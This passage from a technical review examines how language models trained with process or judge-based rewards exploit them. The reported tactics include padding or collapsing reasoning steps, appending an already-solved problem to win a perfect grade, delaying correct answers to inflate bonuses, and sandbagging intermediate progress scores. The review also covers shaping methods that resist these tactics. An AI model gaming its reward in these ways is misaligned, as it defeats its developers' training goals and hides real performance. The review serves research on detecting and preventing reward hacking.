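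The second kind of hacking in PURE came from the baseline, which in one version subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total process reward of 0.6. A three-step answer is left with 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while a one-step answer is left with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step. Because the total subtracted depended on the number of steps, the baseline changed the objective the policy was trained to maximise. Cheng and colleagues solved the problem with a baseline that does not depend on how the answer is divided.

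Rahman and colleagues observed the same behaviour with a formula from earlier work, which gives each step +1 or −1, divides that by the number of steps in its answer, and subtracts the average over all the steps in a group of answers. They attribute the collapse to single-step solutions to the division, since one correct step earns 1 while each of ten correct steps earns 0.1. But those ten steps also add up to 1, so the subtraction seems to matter more. If the average is 0.1, subtracting it from each step leaves the one-step answer with 0.9 and the ten-step answer with a total of 0.

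Another of their formulas pushed in the opposite direction:

reward = 0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole answer.

The model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. In one example, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. This formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

The training algorithm, GRPO, can make even a small incentive to pad matter. If one step is wrong and the verdict is still positive, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward only from 0.979 to 0.990. But GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the answers in a group earn 0.979 and the other half earn 0.990, their advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be if half were wrong and half were right. When all the verdicts in a group agree, padding can therefore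 be the main thing the policy learns from it.

The best of the four formulas credits or blames a step only when the judgement of that step agrees with the direction of the update for the whole answer. Training with it gave an average of 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for training on the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it also made solutions longer and longer, because the scorer marked few errors in long answers and nearly every step in a successful answer kept its credit.

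### Scores that predict success

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) used a scorer that learned from rollouts instead of human labels. Choudhury trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The model played many games. For each action in each situation, Choudhury averaged the results of all the games in which the model had taken that action in that situation, and trained the scorer to predict this average. Choudhury then trained the model to prefer actions with higher scores, with a KL penalty that kept it close to its previous version. This cycle ran three times, with new games and a new scorer each time.

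The success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, achieved 65.7% without training on the game. The scores are Q-values, but Choudhury's algorithm avoids double counting because it only compares two responses in the same situation.

Progress within each cycle eventually levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the scorer in situations outside the scorer's training data. An experiment with a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts shows this directly. The success rate peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on held-out data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but their scores all rose together.

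Choudhury also trained scorers on 70,000 rollouts to test whether more data would help. The paper plots success rate and process reward together only for the scorer trained on fewer rollouts, so it does not establish that more data prevents the decline. Another experiment offers indirect evidence that it helps. In a run based on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then changed the scorer's targets to an equal mix of the original Q-values and the advantages of an existing policy, whose values came from 70,000 rollouts. Training became much steadier, and the success rate reached 82%. This result is consistent with the coverage bounds of Jia and colleagues, but the experiment changed both the kind of signal and the amount of data.

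Tiwari and colleagues audited a second scorer, from the Skywork family, that also estimates the chance of success. They used only its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they reworded its answers without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Answers to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
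|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain in reward, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy stayed near zero. The policy was a small model that could hardly ever solve the problems, so it produced very few correct answers for training to reinforce. The audit therefore shows how far a reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, and a more capable model might have done better with the same scorers.

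### The same failure with one score per answer

Some methods in this literature evaluate the reasoning but give the whole answer a single score. They help separate the effect of dense rewards from the effect of learned rewards.

Rahman and colleagues' best scorer writes an explanation and a judgement for every step, then a verdict on the whole answer. Only the verdict becomes the reward, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. To produce labels without human help or known answers, they ran a larger model 16 times on each solution and took a majority vote on each step. In their main result, a policy trained on the scorer's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on an automatic check. A control policy trained on random rewards did not improve.

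This success depended on rules about format. Without them, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The scorer judged the second solution and gave a perfect reward, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Scorers that judge individual steps failed within 50 to 100 training steps. A scorer trained to give only a verdict also failed, but not until about training step 400. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

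Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, give the clearest record of a gradual collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model solely on grades from a 20-billion-parameter language model, which scored the quality of reasoning in each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader had a reference solution for every problem. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose normally to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. After that, answers grew much longer and received higher grades, but accuracy stopped improving. Beyond step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade reached its maximum of 1. By the end, the model was writing memorised text unrelated to the question.

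Tan and colleagues suggest that the judge's occasional mistakes led to more mistakes. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0 and the eighth, a long one, 0.5. GRPO turns the 0.5 into an advantage of about 2.6, the same as it would give a perfect answer among seven failures. The policy then writes more answers like the long one, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

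This result is more worrying because the judge agreed exactly with the majority of three human graders on 91.2% of 500 answers that the model wrote before this training. Training then moved the model towards answers that the judge graded wrongly.

Their remedy, PAPO, uses an automatic check for correctness and compares grades only among correct answers:

total advantage = advantage from the check + advantage from the grade.

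GRPO normalises each part separately, and the second part is zero for every wrong answer, so a long wrong answer can no longer gain from a generous grade. In the groups of eight that Tan and colleagues used, the formula never gives a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong one, but in larger groups it can. If ten of 16 answers are correct and the judge grades one of those ten 0 and the other nine 1, the correct answer graded 0 gets an advantage of about −2.2, while the wrong answers get about −1.3.

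With PAPO, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 51.3%. With the check alone, it peaked at 46.3% and later fell to 43.0%. One reason for the difference is that the check provides no signal when all the answers in a group are correct, which happens more often as the model improves. Late in training, 69% of the samples provided no signal under the check alone, compared with 44% under PAPO.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the grade with other signals. Assigning random scores to correct answers worked less well than using the check alone, so the grade's benefit did not come only from variation in the reward. When only correct answers could earn a reward for length, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When wrong answers could earn it too, accuracy fell to 1.7%. Restricting the extra reward to correct answers therefore limited the damage from a bad signal but did not eliminate it.

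### What developers have said

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's widely cited report on its first major reasoning model, gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct. The third reason is that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and stated that its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

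This is testimony from experienced developers, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments above because the report gives no training curves for the failed attempts. The report supports "inevitably" by citing the 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which concerned scores for whole answers. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks for the same reason. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, using only automatic checks of correctness and format, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

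DeepSeek used learned rewards for tasks without checkable answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. It also gave a bonus for writing the reasoning in one language, a form of hand shaping that made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. It thus objected to exploitable rewards in large training runs, whether or not they scored individual reasoning steps.

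DeepSeek kept this design in the version it published in Nature in September 2025. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the models received 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek has since worked on learned graders for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. Tan and colleagues adapted their grading instructions from the company's DeepSeekMath-V2 model.

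*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives the step scorer a narrower role. It uses a process reward model only to find the first error in an answer, so that training can preserve the correct part before it. The paper supports this with a test on 30 difficult questions. On eight, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed answer. The extra attempts may explain some of those successes, since the model had 32 more from each beginning. The approach still depends on a learned judgement, but it does not reward the policy for collecting many well-scored steps.

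### Whether redistribution would fail in the same way

These experiments support the view that a learned reward becomes a target. They do not contradict the proofs about return-equivalence, because those proofs assume exact redistribution, which keeps every episode's total reward the same, and none of these experiments used it.

The same scorers would create different incentives if each step's reward were the change in the estimated chance of success, with the true outcome replacing the estimate after the last step. The total reward would then be the outcome minus the initial estimate, as the section on learned estimates of step rewards showed. If that estimate is 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.5 whether it has three steps or ten, and a reply of "Thank you" earns −0.5, like any other wrong answer. The total therefore creates no incentive to add steps, remove them or stop early.

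The experiments also suggest that dense rewards were only part of the problem. Step scores let models cheat in new ways by changing the number of steps, but in Tan and colleagues' experiment, training on a single learned grade for the whole answer collapsed just as completely. The most consistent difference between stable and unstable runs was whether the reward still included the true outcome. In PURE, training on summed scores was stable once every problem had an automatic check, and Tan and colleagues' judge became useful once a check decided which answers it could reward.

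The runs without such checks still improved the models for a time, so a learned reward can stay useful for a while after a policy starts training on it. However, the researchers needed true outcomes to choose which version of a model to keep. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, and Choudhury keeps the policy with the best results on validation tasks. They could not have used the learned reward to decide when to stop, because it was still rising when accuracy began to fall.

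## Tests of methods meant to keep the objective unchanged

Rewarding a model for changes in a step score, and for the true outcome at the end, should remove the incentives, described in the last section, that led models to pad their answers or stop early. Researchers have proposed several such methods, and others that change only how training uses the reward. Most of the experiments measure accuracy, and few check whether training produces the same behaviour as the outcome reward alone would.

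### Subtracting the average step score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two methods from their earlier work on shaping. A process reward model scores each line of reasoning, and an automatic check gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first method subtracts the answer's average step score from every step:

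new score = step score − average step score in the same answer.

For example, scores of 1, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The new scores always sum to zero, so without discounting, the total reward for an answer equals its outcome reward, and extra steps add nothing to it.

The second method is a version of the action-dependent correction that the group used in Montezuma's Revenge. If a wrong answer's total would reach that of the best correct answer, the method lowers the wrong answer's step scores. It also raises the scores of correct answers to match the best one. Suppose the best correct answer has step scores that sum to 2, for a total of 3, and a padded wrong answer has step scores that sum to 10. The method cuts the padded answer's total to just under 3. The best policies stay the best, but the ranking below them can change. A policy that always writes the padded answer earns almost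 3, while one that is right half the time and otherwise earns 0 averages 1.5.

Forbes and colleagues compare both methods with Delta. Gao and colleagues proposed Delta in 2024 after finding that models could collect process rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step receives only the outcome. The reward-to-go from any step before the last is that step's score plus the outcome, so the total for the whole answer is the first step's score plus the outcome. Padding after the first step therefore doesn't raise the total, but a higher score on the first step does.

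The test used VersaPRM, a public dataset with about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning has a label of 1 or −1. For each question, Forbes and colleagues found the answers with the highest total reward and checked whether they were correct. A false positive is a wrong answer with the highest total, and a false negative is a correct answer with a lower total.

| Step scores | False negatives | False positives | Correct, top total | Wrong, lower total |
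|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Action-dependent | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% figure includes correct answers that scored below other correct answers, so it doesn't show how many lost to wrong ones. For example, if one correct answer has six good steps and another has eight, their totals are 7 and 9, and the shorter one counts as a false negative. This still shows an incentive to write more steps. The 3.2% figure is more serious because those wrong answers make up about 30% of all answers with a top total.

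Delta's false positives should be read with similar caution. With equal weights on the step scores and the outcome, a correct answer with a good first step totals 2 under Delta, and no wrong answer can total more than 1. A wrong answer can therefore rank top only if the dataset has no correct answer with a good first step for that question. Most of the 13.5% probably comes from questions with no correct answer in the dataset. Under average subtraction, wrong answers to those questions total 0, so the test does not count them as top because it requires a positive total.

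The zeros in the last two rows follow from the formulas and would appear for any data. The study described in the published abstract ranks stored answers without training a model. It shows that the original scores reward the wrong things in a real dataset, but not how a policy would behave after training on the corrected scores.

### Rewards at the last step

Subtracting the average fixes an answer's total but breaks the causal condition from the section on exact redistribution, because the average includes steps the model has not yet written. The following example is a derivation, not a result Forbes and colleagues report.

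An answer has four steps, and the first three each score 1. The model then chooses between a correct ending, which the process reward model wrongly scores −1, and a wrong ending, which it scores 1. With the correct ending, the average score is 0.5, so the last step receives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, plus the outcome reward of 1, for a total of −0.5. With the wrong ending, the average is 1, so the last step receives 0.

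| Method | Total, correct ending | Total, wrong ending | Last step, correct ending | Last step, wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores added unchanged | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average subtracted | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the subtraction, the totals rank the endings correctly, but the reward-to-go at the last step is still higher for the wrong one. In an answer with n steps, a fraction 1 − 1/n of any error in the last step's score remains in that comparison, which is three quarters for the four steps here. The reversal would disappear if the weight on the step scores were below 2/3.

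This affects algorithms that judge each step by its reward-to-go, such as PPO and the version of GRPO that adds up the scores of the current and later steps. It does not affect algorithms that give every token the total for the whole answer, but there the step scores cancel out, so training is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Subtracting the sum of all the earlier scores at the last step, in place of that step's own score, would avoid the problem. The two endings would then receive −3 + 1 = −2 and −3 + 0 = −3.

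### A bonus for useful tool calls

A method can also measure progress by interrupting the model and asking for an answer. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. It asks for an answer just before the code runs and again after the model has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the bonus for using the tool is the second score minus the first. Training normalises this bonus within a group of eight attempts, as GRPO does with the outcome, and gives it a weight of 0.15.

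Feng and colleagues point out that the bonus has the form of a change in potential, and they cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues. They call the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because they normalise the bonus within each group and the early answers only approximate a state's value.

A further gap, which they do not discuss, is that the bonus covers only the change from just before the tool call to the end, not the change from the start of the answer to the call. The model writes the reasoning in that first part, so it can influence the score that the bonus subtracts. If it already has the right answer before the call and keeps it, the bonus is 0. If it has a wrong answer before the call and the right one afterwards, the bonus is 2. The model could therefore get a larger bonus by leaving a problem unsolved until after the call.

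The low weight limits this incentive, but group normalisation can restore it. Suppose all eight attempts end with the right answer in the right format, and only one of them had a wrong answer before the call. The bonus gives that attempt an advantage of about 2.6, or 0.4 after weighting. The outcome reward does not offset this, because it gives every attempt an advantage of zero.

Feng and colleagues report no behaviour of this kind. Their model's answers got shorter during training, and it averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best earlier model of the same type. They also tested a variant that rewards the sum of the two early scores instead of the difference. Its training accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below that of ordinary GRPO. It averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, against 72.0% for the full method. Feng and colleagues explain that the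 model could raise both scores by writing its answer early. Because the two versions use the same measurements, the comparison is good evidence that differences are harder to exploit than sums.

### Potentials with a length penalty

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, apply the idea to mathematical reasoning. They cut each answer into 8 or 16 segments. At each boundary they make the model answer immediately, several times, and use the share of correct answers as the potential. The advantage of a segment is

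outcome + 0.3 × (γ × potential after − potential before).

The factor γ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that starts and ends at a potential of 0.8 therefore loses 0.08 before weighting, while a short one loses almost nothing.

A discount that depends on length breaks the cancellation, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it alters the original policy. They chose it deliberately because the outcome reward does not penalize long answers. They prove the weaker guarantee that any correct answer earns more than any wrong one if the weight on the bonus is below 0.5. With their weight of 0.3, a segment of a correct answer gets at least 0.7 and a segment of a wrong answer at most 0.3.

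Across three models, SHAPE was 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. The length penalty also changed the objective, so these results do not isolate the effect of potential-based credit. The published comparisons do not include a version with γ fixed at 1, which would come closest to the original theorem. When Ai and colleagues lowered the minimum γ to 0.7, performance collapsed, which they attribute to a penalty large enough to punish real progress. At γ = 0.7, a segment that raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 receives 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01.

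Ai and colleagues also examine a rival method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), whose bonus for each segment is the outcome minus the current potential. The intermediate potentials do not cancel over an answer in the formula the paper gives, although the paper states that they do. For a correct answer with three segments and an outcome of 1, potentials of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 give bonuses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 1.3. Potentials of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 2.6, so the model receives a larger bonus when the potential stays low until the end.

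Ai and colleagues call this sandbagging, and looked for it by counting how often the potential fell from one segment to the next. The rate declined steadily during training under SHAPE, but under MRT it fluctuated and rose sharply several times late in the run. This is consistent with sandbagging, but the count cannot distinguish a model that gains by lowering the potential from one whose training has become unstable.

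### A potential based on remaining length

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how much of an answer remains. Each token gets a reward of −(1 − γ), and the model predicts the discounted sum of the remaining rewards. This prediction lies between −1 and 0 and approaches 0 as the answer nears its end.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of this prediction in reinforcement learning. Penalizing tokens in the reward changes the objective, because the policy then also aims for short answers. Using the prediction as a potential leaves the objective unchanged if the potential stays fixed during training and equals zero at the end of each episode, and the shaping term uses the same discount as the task. They recommend freezing the prediction model before training the policy, since its predictions describe the policy it learned from. They did no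 reinforcement learning with the model, so the proposal is untested.

The condition on the discount is easy to break. The length model needs a γ below 1, whereas training on a language model's final answer often uses no discount at all. If the model's predictions are right on average, the bonus γΦ(next) − Φ(current) averages 1 − γ per token. Discounting cancels this over an answer, but without discounting it accumulates. With γ = 0.999, an extra 1,000 tokens would add about 1, as much as a correct answer, before any weight on the bonus. A signal meant to mark progress towards the end would then reward the model for taking longer. (This calculation follows from the definitions and does not appear in the paper.)

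| Method | What its authors claim | What weakens the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | The form of potential-based shaping, without a full guarantee | Group normalisation, and no bonus for the stretch before the tool call |
| SHAPE | Every correct answer earns more than any wrong one | A discount that depends on length, by design |
| Length Value Model | The same best policies under three conditions | A potential that changes during training, or a discount that differs from the task's |

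### Partial credit on purpose

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, start from the same theorem and reject its main condition. They train agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged data warehouse. A program first generates the correct final state of each task and then corrupts the files, so it can score how much of the work an agent has completed. This score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a whole run is

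1 if the agent submits a correct result, otherwise 0, plus 0.25 × final Φ.

Potential-based shaping would set the final Φ to zero. Hu and colleagues keep it, and state that this "deliberately changes the objective".

Their reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of runs with equal rewards. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight runs in a group fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Any method that preserves each run's total reward leaves those eight totals equal. Partial credit makes them differ, so the agent can learn from failures that got further than others.

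A successful run earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so every success outranks every failure. But a policy that never succeeds can still outrank one that sometimes does. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that always gets 90% of the way but never succeeds averages 0.225. The paper acknowledges that such reversals can occur when a policy's results vary. However, the bound in the section on learned estimates implies that the best policy under the combined reward has a success rate at most 0.25 below the highest achievable.

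Other features make Φ hard to exploit. A program computes it from the hidden correct state, so there is no learned judge to mislead. Φ depends only on the final files, so an agent cannot collect credit by repeating a step, and Φ falls if the agent destroys finished work. Before accepting an environment, Hu and colleagues check that 14 attempts to game the score all receive zero.

The evidence on final performance is positive but thin. On 18 tasks from a separate benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.25 before training, 0.25 after training on success alone and 0.29 after training with partial credit. It fully solved 6%, 6% and 11% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, a difference of one task. Another version, which gave the agent the level of Φ at every step instead of the change in Φ, also averaged 0.29, but more of its runs used up the available context before submitting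 anything.

### Leaving the reward alone

Some methods avoid these conditions because they never turn credit into a reward. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) replaces PPO's critic with fresh rollouts. The current model completes the answer several times from intermediate points in it, and a step's advantage is the change in estimated success rate from the point before it to the point after it. VinePPO has no separately trained scorer, so a policy can exploit only the answer check itself or chance errors in the estimates, which average out.

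Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of math problems with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less compute time. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. Both methods optimize the same reward, so this second result suggests that better credit assignment can change what a model learns as well as how quickly it learns.

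Fresh rollouts take a lot of computation if the model has to complete a long answer each time. SHAPE uses less by forcing answers that stop after 16 tokens. Training with eight segments took 1.17 times as much computation as training with one. But such a short answer measures whether the model can already state the result, so it may undervalue a promising method that needs more work.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the reward unchanged. GRPO spreads the advantage evenly over the tokens in a response. This method keeps the overall amount the same but gives more to tokens that strongly influence the final answer and less to the others. One version measures influence by masking tokens and observing how the model's answer changes. Another needs less computation because it estimates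 influence from gradients. Both significantly outperformed GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, and masking gave the best results.

A method can preserve the total advantage in each answer and still change the direction of training. In an invented example, token A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and token B 60%, and the average success rate is 70%. A success therefore has an advantage of 0.3 and a failure −0.7. With equal weights, A averages 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10 and B averages −0.10. Now suppose the method gives A a weight of 0.4 in successful answers, where it appears unimportant, and 1.6 in failures, where it appears decisive. A's average becomes 0.096 − 0.224, or about −0.13. If B keeps a weight of 1, training now favours B. The weights of other tokens in each answer can offset these changes, so the total advantage stays the same.

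How often this happens in practice is unknown. Li, Kang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. It measures how much a token changes the model's answer, which may be only loosely connected to whether the checker accepts that answer. Masking a token also creates text unlike the model's usual input.

### Retraining the scorer

PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) retains a learned reward but is designed to keep it from going out of date. It computes token rewards by comparing the token probabilities of a language model, the scorer, with those of a reference model. During the run, PRIME keeps training the scorer to predict whether the policy's newest answers are correct. These new examples can correct the scorer's overestimates, as they can with Ren and colleagues' refitted step rewards.

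In Cui and colleagues' main comparison, PRIME reached the same training reward as an outcome-only method in 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. They also tested a scorer frozen before the run. Its accuracy declined as the policy changed, while the retrained scorers remained more accurate. This supports the coverage explanation in the section on learned estimates.

PRIME, however, does not preserve the objective. Its token rewards add up to the scorer's estimate of success, which training adds to the true outcome. Retraining the scorer corrects an error only after the policy has produced examples of it, and the rewards for individual steps can be wrong even when their total is correct. Ai and colleagues include PRIME among methods prone to reward hacking, although they do not test it.

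### Removing the step scores during training

A designer can phase out a learned score that is useful early but harmful later. In games, phasing out an exploration bonus led to a collapse in the game score. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports more success with this approach in a language model that edits film trailers.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task. Three are fairly short: choosing shots, ordering them, and deciding where each shot starts and ends. The fourth, Fine Cut, adds sound, music and transitions, and took the untrained model 87 turns on average. The outcome score is based on a comparison with the released trailer, a language model's judgment, or both. A different language model scores each turn as 1, 0 or −1, for example giving 1 for finding new and relevant information.

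One run used only the outcome. A second added the turn scores with a fixed weight of 0.5. A third started from the second run's model after 20 updates, reduced the weight to zero by update 30, then trained on the outcome alone until update 50. The table shows the models' results on 81 new tasks, with four attempts at each. The fixed-weight run's average on the shorter tasks was calculated from the published overall score.

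| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, three shorter tasks | 0.388 | 0.559 | about 0.41 | 0.568 |
| Score, Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 32 | 84 | 144 | 130 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Turns with signs of self-correction | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
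| Attempts that ran out of budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome fell after update 30. The model went on inspecting material and calling tools, and in 44.1% of attempts it ran out of turns or text before finishing. In PURE, too, a learned score rose as true performance fell. The rewarded actions here were useful in moderation, which may explain why the model still improved on Fine Cut.

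Reducing the weight to zero prevented most of this damage. On the three shorter tasks, the scores were effectively tied (0.568 against 0.559), especially given only one training run per method. The model did better at ordering shots and slightly worse at the other two tasks. The gain on Fine Cut is much larger, but it comes from 26 tasks, and the judge that scored them also supplied the outcome reward during training. Zhao and colleagues also saw the fixed-weight run before choosing when to reduce the weight, so a designer without a reliable outcome score could not easily copy the schedule.

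A further experiment shows that density alone does not make a signal useful. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to match, token by token, a copy of itself given extra information, with no outcome reward. When the copy was given reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, close to the untrained model's 0.284. When it was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

### Behaviour that outlasts the reward

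For the last 20 updates, the third run trained on exactly the same reward as the first. If the turn scores had affected only the speed of learning, the two models should have been moving towards the same behaviour. But at the end, the third model still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the first, wrote two thirds more reasoning per turn and ran out of budget about 20 times as often. Its reasoning was also longer than that of the model still receiving turn scores.

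This has two possible explanations. The third model may have been returning slowly to the first model's behaviour and needed more than 20 updates to get there. Or the early scores may have led it to a different local optimum, where long reasoning and frequent inspection increase the outcome reward itself. The higher score on Fine Cut and the continued increase in reasoning fit the second explanation better, but there was only one run of each kind, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

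Either explanation limits what a guarantee about the final objective can ensure. Setting the weight to zero stops training from directly rewarding the judge's preferences, but it does not undo what the model has already learned from them. Training on the outcome reward will correct a habit that lowers that reward, as it partly did with the unfinished attempts. But nothing in later training discourages a habit that does not affect the outcome reward, so an unwanted one could persist after the judge's score is removed.
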